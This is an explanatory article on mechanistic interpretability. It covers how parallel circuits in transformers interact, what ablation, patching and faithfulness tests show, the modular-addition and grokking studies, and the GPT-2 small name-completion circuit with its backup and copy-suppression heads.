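# How Parallel Circuits in Trained Neural Networks Interact, and Whether Finding Them One by One Explains the Whole Network

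## Circuits, parallel paths and the step from parts to whole

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by gradually adjusting them to improve the network's predictions. The resulting program is not written by a person and can't be read directly from the weights, so researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of connected internal parts that carry out one recognisable behaviour, such as adding two numbers or repeating a name from earlier in a sentence.

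Many circuits in a network run at the same time and write to a shared state, so each can change what the others do. Finding one circuit therefore does not explain the whole network. Whether a collection of circuits explains the whole depends on how they interact, and that depends on how the network is built.

### From text to a score for the next word

Most of the relevant research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

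Each token starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding. That list is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum that the network keeps at every position in the text. The network then passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds to the stream with two kinds of component:

- An **attention head** copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can attend to, and the match between query and key decides how much attention each position gets.
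- An **MLP layer** (multi-layer perceptron) works at a single position. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the activations of several thousand neurons, applies a non-linear function to each, and multiplies the result back down to the size of the stream.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the output of a head at position i as

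output(i) = W_O W_V · Σⱼ A(i,j) x(j)

Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j, A(i,j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O are weight matrices that determine what the head copies and how it writes the copy. Where a head copies from is thus separate from what it copies.

A much-studied example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran 100,000 sentences of this type through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong name, averaged 3.56, corresponding to odds of about 35 to 1. This measure suits the study of components because the logits come almost directly from a sum of the components'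 outputs. A component that adds 1 to the difference does so whatever the others contribute, whereas its effect on the probability depends on what the probability already was. A component that raises both logits equally does not change the difference.

### Parallel paths

The architecture makes the attention heads in a layer run in parallel, with none using another's output. Textbooks usually describe the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs. Each head therefore makes its own addition to one shared stream.

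Parallel circuits need not interfere with one another. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while an attention head typically works in 64 or 128, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream. But the stream has too few dimensions for every neuron to have its own. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1. Networks seem to get around this limit partly through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap.

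Because the stream is a sum, a simple transformer splits into separate paths. Take a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, ignore a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and hold the attention patterns fixed. Write E for the embedding, U for the unembedding, and H₁ and H₂ for the combined action of the heads in layers one and two. Each layer passes the stream along unchanged and adds its own output, so

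logits = U(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)E = UE + UH₁E + UH₂E + UH₂H₁E

Every term is a route from the input to the output. UE goes through no heads, so it can only reflect which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). UH₁E and UH₂E go through one head each, and UH₂H₁E goes through one head in each layer. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 paths, and the output is the sum of their contributions.

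This is close to the best case for explaining a network piece by piece, yet the pieces still aren't quite independent. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have zero weight on some pattern only because another head already handles it. Inspecting the first head alone would give the wrong idea of why its weight is zero.

### Composition

The larger complication is that attention patterns are not fixed. A head in layer two computes its queries and keys from a stream that already contains the output of layer one, so an earlier head can change where a later head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The later head can use the earlier output to compute its queries (Q-composition), its keys (K-composition) or the values it copies (V-composition). V-composition gives the UH₂H₁E term above. Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern itself, which a sum over fixed paths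 cannot capture.

The main example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Durs" followed by "ley", and "Durs" appears again later, the head predicts "ley" next.

1. A head in layer one copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "ley" now carries a record that "Durs" came just before.
2. A head in layer two, working at the new "Durs", forms a query that matches this record and so attends to "ley".
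3. The same head copies "ley" to the output and raises its logit.

To test the account, they fed the model random tokens repeated three times, so that the ordinary statistics of language would not help, and the heads attended where the account predicted. Where the induction head attends depends entirely on the earlier head, so treating the two as separate contributions to the logits would miss the algorithm they carry out together.

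Elhage and colleagues found that V-composition had only a small effect on their two-layer model without MLPs, though they suspected it would matter more in larger models. Their first map of composition was incomplete even for this simple network, because a software bug had hidden some of it. They later corrected the map to show that two of the induction heads also depended on a head that attended to the last several tokens.

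### Where the word "circuit" comes from

The term predates this work on language models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and put forward three claims that they called speculative:

1. **Features** are the fundamental units of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, and researchers can rigorously study and understand it.
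2. **Circuits** are features connected by weights. Researchers can study and understand these too.
3. **Universality**: similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The support for these claims was uneven. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. In one, they set the weights by hand according to their theory and got a working curve detector. They acknowledged that their evidence for universality was only anecdotal.

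One circuit in InceptionV1 shows parallel mechanisms interacting. It has a pathway for dog heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway for dog heads facing right. Over three layers, each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast, and then both feed into neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way. A description of the left-facing pathway alone would leave out the inhibition and how the two pathways combine.

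Work on language models mostly uses a coarser notion of a circuit. Wang and colleagues treat components such as attention heads as the parts of a circuit, whereas Olah and colleagues used features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with between 234 and 1,188 components (heads and MLP layers) but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Researchers can test a few hundred components one at a time, but a circuit that includes a whole MLP layer doesn't show which of the layer's thousands of neurons contributed.

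### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it and observing the network's output. Ablation removes the component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation instead substitutes an average over many inputs. Researchers can also insert the value that the component has on a different input.

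Activation patching builds on that last idea. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and pair it with "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves the activations, runs it on the other, and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. Since only the landmark differs, any change in the answer points to a component that handles the landmark. There are two directions:

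- **Noising** puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary.
- **Denoising** puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient.

These sound like mirror images, but they can give opposite answers. Heimersheim and Nanda consider two components, A and B, that feed a third, C:

| How C depends on A and B | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
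|---|---|---|
| C needs both (AND) | Breaks the behaviour | Has no effect |
| C needs only one (OR) | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

The OR row is the difficult case for parallel circuits. If either of two mechanisms can produce the output alone, knocking out just one leaves the output intact, so an experimenter who noises one component at a time could conclude that neither matters. Real models contain such cases, including backup heads, which take over when the usual heads fail.

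### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit as a whole, and later work still uses them.

**Faithfulness** asks how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues measure it as the difference in average logit difference between the whole model and the circuit alone, so lower is better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a normalised version in which higher usually means better:

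f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the performance measure, usually the logit difference; N is the full network, C the circuit alone, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. If the full network scores 4, the circuit 3.4 and the fully ablated network 1, then f = 2.4/3 = 0.8. The value of f is 0 when the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated network and 1 when it matches the full network.

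A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that push against the right answer. It then outperforms the model it is supposed to explain, which is a problem for an explanation. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 heads running alone did better than the intact model. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers use "faithfulness" for two separate goals, finding the parts that help performance and finding every part that affects it, and they propose a separate score for each. The second goal is the relevant one for explaining a network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation procedure often shift scores significantly.

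**Completeness** asks whether the circuit includes everything that the model uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues explain the need for it with a toy model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, yet it is half of the mechanism. Their remedy is to damage the circuit and the full model in the same way and see whether they still agree. With F for average performance, M for the full model and K for any set of parts taken from the circuit C, they require that

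|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

be small for every choice of K. Now propose C₁ as the whole circuit and let K be all of C₁. The proposed circuit is empty and fails, while the model carries on using C₂. The large gap exposes the omission.

Testing every choice of K is impractical, because a circuit of 30 components has over a billion subsets. Researchers instead sample some subsets and search for ones that fail, so a circuit that passes could still fail on a subset nobody tested. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) uses a less computationally intensive test, which removes the circuit and measures how well the rest of the network does the task.

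**Minimality** asks whether every part of the circuit is needed. For each component v there should be some set K of other parts such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The set K is needed because components can be redundant. In the toy model, removing a piece of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is running, but the same piece becomes indispensable once C₂ is removed. How much a component matters can therefore depend on which other components are present.

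### Local and global accounts

All of these tests use a chosen set of inputs, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside that set. The choice of comparison further limits which components patching can find. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss components that establish that the answer is a country, however essential they are, because they do the same thing in both runs.

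The result is a local account, which explains one behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. A global account would cover what the network computes on all its inputs, including how its mechanisms combine. Good local accounts do not guarantee a global one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, warns that a circuit can explain average behaviour and still miss a pathway that is active only on unusual or adversarial prompts.

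### From parts to whole

Why expect local accounts to build up into a global one at all? The hope goes back to Olah and colleagues, who accepted that claims about circuits are much smaller than claims about whole models, but thought that with enough effort "statements about model behavior could be broken down into statements about circuits". They did not spell out what would have to be true for that to work. The version below is a reconstruction, and its wording comes from none of the authors named so far:

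1. A circuit that researchers discover is the mechanism of the behaviour.
2. The same mechanism serves all inputs of that kind.
3. The effects of circuits combine predictably.
4. The circuits and their interactions are few enough to describe.

Therefore, cataloguing the circuits explains the network.

Either premise can fail without the other, and each can fail partly or completely. The toy model with two circuits is a counterexample to premise 1, since half of a mechanism can be mistaken for the whole if nobody tests completeness. No single patching experiment can establish premise 2, which needs evidence from inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

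Premise 3 requires less than it may seem to, because effects don't have to add up. In the toy model, removing either C₁ or C₂ alone has no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Adding the two separate effects gives zero, which is badly wrong, but anyone who knows about the OR can predict all three results. The induction head is also an interaction that researchers have described. The premise would fail if there were interactions that nobody had found, or that changed from one input to the next in ways nobody could describe.

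Premise 4 is about size. A hundred circuits have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and if most of these interact in their own way, the catalogue will be too large to use long before it is complete. Even an exact account can be too large to understand. Elhage and colleagues expanded one-layer, attention-only transformers into tables that show how each token affects the prediction of every other, for all inputs, and concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table for a single head has around 2.5 billion entries, which they conceded was far too much for a person to hold in mind.

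## Modular addition: a small network explained almost completely

For networks that learn modular addition, researchers have an explanation that covers every possible input and is still short enough to understand. Of all the cases, this one best supports the hope that explaining the parts of a network will explain the whole.

Modular addition wraps around like a clock. Three hours after 11 is 2, so 11 + 3 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign, and the logits at the equals sign give the answer. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They trained the network on 30% of these and tested it on the rest.

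### The algorithm

The network represents numbers as points on circles. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. At frequency 1 the numbers go round the circle once, in order. At frequency 14 they go round 14 times, so neighbouring numbers end up further apart. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a few frequencies.
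2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these together to get waves in a+b, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights combine these waves into cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The logits add up the results from all the frequencies.

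This network relies on five of the 56 distinct frequencies available: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four networks trained from other random starting points each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

An attention head can multiply because its output is its attention weight times the content it copies, and both can depend on the inputs. Two of the heads form products this way, each at one frequency. The other two only strengthen all five frequencies, and the MLP layer forms the remaining products.

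Each frequency nearly has its own circuit. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Each group of neurons then affects the logits almost entirely at its own frequency. However, all five frequencies share the two amplifying heads.

### A worked example modulo 7

An example with a smaller modulus shows why the network needs several frequencies. For 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7, the table gives the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/7) for every candidate c.

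| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 (off by one) | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 (off by two) | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 (off by three) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but its lead is only 0.38, which a little noise could reverse. The closest wrong answer is different for each frequency, so adding the scores across frequencies increases the lead to 3.5.

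The problem is worse modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues calculate that an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost the same as the right answer. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35.

As in the toy model with two identical circuits, the effects of removing parts are predictable but don't add up. Removing any one frequency cuts the correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer by 1.9, and three such cuts would total 5.7, more than the whole lead. The sum is too large because the closest wrong answer depends on which frequency is removed.

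### Removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by deleting parts of the computation and measuring the loss on the test inputs. The loss is the average negative log probability the network gives to the right answer, so lower is better. Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 single-frequency neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
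| Keep only the sine and cosine directions of the five frequencies in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not. In the four other networks, removing all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, again worse than guessing.

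This is strong evidence that the network needs the five frequencies and very little else. But the simplified network does better than the real one, so the explanation leaves out something that slightly hurts performance. A weighted sum of the five waves explains 95% of the variance in the logits. The other 5% has little effect on whether the answer is right, but it is still part of what the network computes.

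### Memorising and generalising circuits

The finished network resulted from a competition between two mechanisms. Early in training, the network memorised its training examples and failed on nearly everything else. After thousands more passes through the data, it suddenly became accurate on the test inputs too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

To see what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues went back to saved copies of the network and tracked two quantities. Restricted loss uses only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures performance on the training examples, which shows how much the network still depends on memorisation. Training fell into three phases:

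- **Memorisation** (up to 1,400 passes): training loss fell, and so did excluded loss. The network was not yet using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation** (1,400 to 9,400 passes): excluded loss rose while training loss stayed flat, so the network was moving from memorised answers to the trigonometric circuit. Restricted loss began to fall, but test loss did not.
- **Cleanup** (9,400 to 14,000 passes): the memorising mechanism faded and test loss dropped sharply.

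In the second phase, the general circuit was already forming, but the network as a whole still failed on new inputs. A correct description of that circuit would have wrongly predicted the network's behaviour, because the other mechanism was adding to the same logits. Nobody could have calculated these two measures at the time, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

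Why does the general circuit win? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) · (sum of squared weights)

In this account, a circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If two circuits both fit the training data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples. The general circuit already gets new examples right, so its weights don't need to grow. Above some critical amount of data, the general circuit is therefore more efficient. The network still memorises first because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

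Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables of adjustable strength. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

The theory also led to predictions about real networks, which are better evidence than an explanation after the fact. If a network has learned to add and then continues training on too few examples, memorisation should take over again. This happened, and test accuracy dropped sharply around a critical amount of data that did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The theory also allowed, but did not require, the two circuits to settle into a lasting mixture near that amount. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed this, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy.

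Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. The theory also depends on circuits falling into two groups with nothing in between, but Varma and colleagues expect realistic networks to have many kinds of circuit, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

### Clock and pizza

Networks can add perfectly in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Standard transformers used the method above, which the paper calls the clock algorithm. Networks with fixed attention that didn't depend on the input used a different method, the pizza algorithm.

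The pizza algorithm avoids multiplying the inputs by averaging their positions on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that angle gives 6, the right sum. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, and doubling gives 18, which is also 6 on a clock. The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 1 and 7, although the sums are different. The formulas for the two algorithms' scores differ by one factor:

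clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle.

Running several copies of the algorithm in parallel largely fixes this, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's embedding, accuracy was 32.8%. It was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. Even a correct explanation of any one copy would therefore lead us to badly underestimate how well the whole network adds.

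The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much attention could respond to the input and found a sharp transition from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention became more responsive. In wider networks, the transition occurred at a higher level of responsiveness. Networks near the transition may run the clock algorithm at some frequencies and the pizza algorithm at others.

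Many networks fitted neither description. Among the transformers Zhong and colleagues trained that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work. The almost complete account therefore applies to only some of the networks that can add.

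Even the distinction between clock and pizza gets blurry when the parts are combined. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined a network with fixed attention, which should follow the pizza formula. The pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in its logits, but the clock formula explained 98%. The cause was a weaker signal in most neurons at twice their main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

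−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

For opposite inputs, w(a−b) is 180 degrees, so the first factor is +1 and the term supports the right answer where the pizza algorithm contributes nothing. For identical inputs, the factor is −1, so the term reduces a score that was already large. The main mechanism is the pizza algorithm, but adding this term makes the combined output look like that of the clock algorithm.

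Zhong and colleagues had also noticed these doubled frequencies and judged that they played no significant role in the final predictions. The findings are compatible, because a signal can change the size of the scores a lot while changing few of the answers. But they show that how researchers classify a network can depend on whether they look at one part or at the total.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that clock and pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. By the Chinese remainder theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. The networks seem to do something similar, but approximately. In one pizza network, neurons with a frequency of 15 responded to numbers 59/15 ≈ 4 apart. Each frequency thus narrows the answer to a set of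 roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several frequencies together single one out. This description explains how the parts combine, but not whether a given network multiplies its inputs or averages them. That detail still matters for predicting what happens when someone damages a particular component.

### Compact proofs

Ablations can show that an explanation is roughly right without showing how much of the network it covers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a program that uses the network's weights to calculate an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach.

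A good explanation of the network should allow a guarantee close to its true accuracy, using a shorter calculation than running it on every input. Running every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A program that always returns "at least 0%" is short, but its guarantee is useless. For anything the explanation doesn't cover, the proof has to assume the worst case. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method can assess any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it.

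Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers. Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. Splitting the network into its separate paths reduced the work to about 2²⁵ operations, with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that used more of the explanation took only about 2²¹ operations, but guaranteed only 70.2%. Good explanations of the parts can still give a poor guarantee for the whole network, partly because small unexplained errors accumulate. Unless we know how the errors in different components combine, a proof has to cover the worst case, even when the errors mostly cancel in practice.

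Yip and colleagues applied the test to the part of the modular addition network that earlier work had left as a black box. Researchers knew what went into the MLP layer and what came out, but they had checked this by running every input. In pizza networks, Yip and colleagues found, the layer approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network approximates the integral by adding up rectangles under the curve, one from each neuron. For its four main frequencies, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%. Without running every input, the researchers could prove only that the error was no more than 48% to 70%. A bound below 100% shows some real understanding, but these bounds are far above the actual error. The researchers attribute the gap to not knowing how to calculate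 efficiently how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

Compact proofs can also reveal flaws in explanations that pass other tests. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied a generalisation of modular addition in which networks learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for this task. When Wu and colleagues turned one of these proposals into a proof, it could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks they trained. A proof based on their own explanation, which builds on both proposals, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and ran about three times as fast as checking every input. For many of the networks where this proof failed, they found specific ways the network differed from their explanation.

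Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network for which that team's explanation could not hold, and got results in the same direction as before, so the interventions had not settled whether the explanation was correct. However, a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. The earlier proposal described real features of the neurons but left too much unspecified to be used in a proof.

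### Why a global account is possible here

Several features of modular addition make it unusually easy to explain the whole network from explanations of its parts. The most important is that researchers can test all 12,769 inputs, so they don't have to extrapolate from a chosen subset.

The network also has only one task, whose structure mathematicians already understood. Once Nanda and colleagues noticed that the activations were periodic, Fourier analysis, the standard way to split a signal into waves, gave them a natural way to break the computation into parts. Language models also use trigonometric methods for addition, but they use them alongside other partial methods and perform many other tasks.

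The parts also interfere little with one another. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), all the earlier studies of modular addition found disjoint circuits for different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this separation in two-layer networks to training. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one comes to dominate depends on their initial strengths and phase alignment. Because most neurons end up with a single dominant frequency and the frequencies combine mainly by addition in the logits, the interactions are simple. They are also few, since five frequencies make only ten pairs.

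Nanda and colleagues analysed the network after weight decay had removed most of the memorising circuit. Halfway through training, an explanation of the whole network would also have had to cover that circuit, including the answers it stored and how strong it was relative to the general circuit.

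## A 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small and the heads that replace or oppose it

GPT-2 small learned to predict text from the web, not just to add numbers, so any circuit in it works alongside mechanisms for grammar, facts and much else. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how this model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Only 16 of these heads fit a simple explanation of how the model finds the right name. Another eight matter mainly when researchers remove other heads, and two make the right name less likely.

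### How the circuit finds the name

A simple rule is enough for this task: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit follows roughly this rule in four stages. (In labels such as 9.6, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.)

1. **Duplicate-token heads** (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
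2. **Previous-token heads** (2.2 and 4.11) and **induction heads** (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) provide similar information by another route. The previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". The induction heads, working at the second "John", then attend to "went".
3. **S-inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with S for "subject") work at the final "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the record left there, and write a signal that changes the queries of the name movers.
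4. **Name-mover heads** (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also work at the final "to". Because of the signal, they attend mostly to "Mary" rather than "John", and they copy the name they attend to into the output.

The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The outputs of earlier heads feed into the keys of the induction heads, the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the queries of the name movers.

The induction heads would normally help to predict "went" after a second "John", but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens, but the example shows that knowing a component's main function may not be enough to tell what it contributes to a particular circuit.

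The S-inhibition heads send two signals at once. One says which name to avoid, and the other says which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences and measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

| Name signal | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
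| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed. T is 1, 0 or −1 when the name signal is correct, random or reversed. The two parallel signals combine predictably, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference, and the position signal matters more.

### Path patching

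Ordinary activation patching can show that an S-inhibition head matters, but the effect could travel through any later head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one component on another through their direct connection. They paired each sentence with a corrupted version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". To test whether head 8.6 affects the queries of the name movers, the procedure is:

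1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give head 8.6 its output from the corrupted sentence. Hold every other head at its original output, and let the MLP layers and normalisation respond as usual.
3. Record the queries that the name movers would compute in this run. They can differ from the normal queries only because of head 8.6, since no other head could respond to the change.
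4. Run the original sentence once more, insert the recorded queries, and let everything after them respond as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with its normal value, averaging over at least 200 pairs of sentences.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, and found the name movers. They then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries, and so on back to the previous-token heads. If they missed a head at one stage, they could therefore also miss the heads that feed it.

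They also tested whether the name movers copy the names they attend to. When they passed names through each name mover's weights, the same name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Results of the three tests

With the other heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. However, this test left all the MLP layers running. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all eleven reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name, "John". The circuit does not explain what these layers contribute together.

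A smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads fell only 0.1 short of the full model, so it would be the better explanation if faithfulness were the only criterion.

The smaller circuit failed the completeness test. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers, from both that circuit and the full model, the full model did much better. The 26-head circuit passed these checks, but a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. One set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. These gaps show that the circuit is missing something that nobody had identified, and the researchers could not explain why removing these mixtures of heads caused them.

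In the minimality test, removing each head changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1% of the original value once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads. The test counts increases as well as decreases. With the other two name movers gone, removing head 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

The account did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should cause more errors. With that sentence added, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from under 1%.

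### Backup heads

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that seem to do the same thing. Wang and colleagues removed the three known name movers together to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to break.

They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads now supplied the answer. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers". Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to "John". The group's boundary is somewhat arbitrary. It includes heads above a 2% threshold that did not already belong to another class, so it leaves out some S-inhibition heads that also contributed after the removal.

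This is a real case of the OR problem from the two-circuit toy model. In a later replication, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

The recovery also came partly from the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the logit of "Mary". Once the name movers were gone, these heads lowered it less, and head 10.7 even began to raise it slightly.

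### Why some heads oppose the right answer

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads help the model hedge, because confident mistakes are costly in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more general explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict that the next word will be "love", which has already appeared.
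2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In the sentence about the store, the name movers predict "Mary" because it appears earlier in the text, and head 10.7 suppresses it for the same reason. The suppression makes the right answer less likely here, but it improves the model's predictions on ordinary text.

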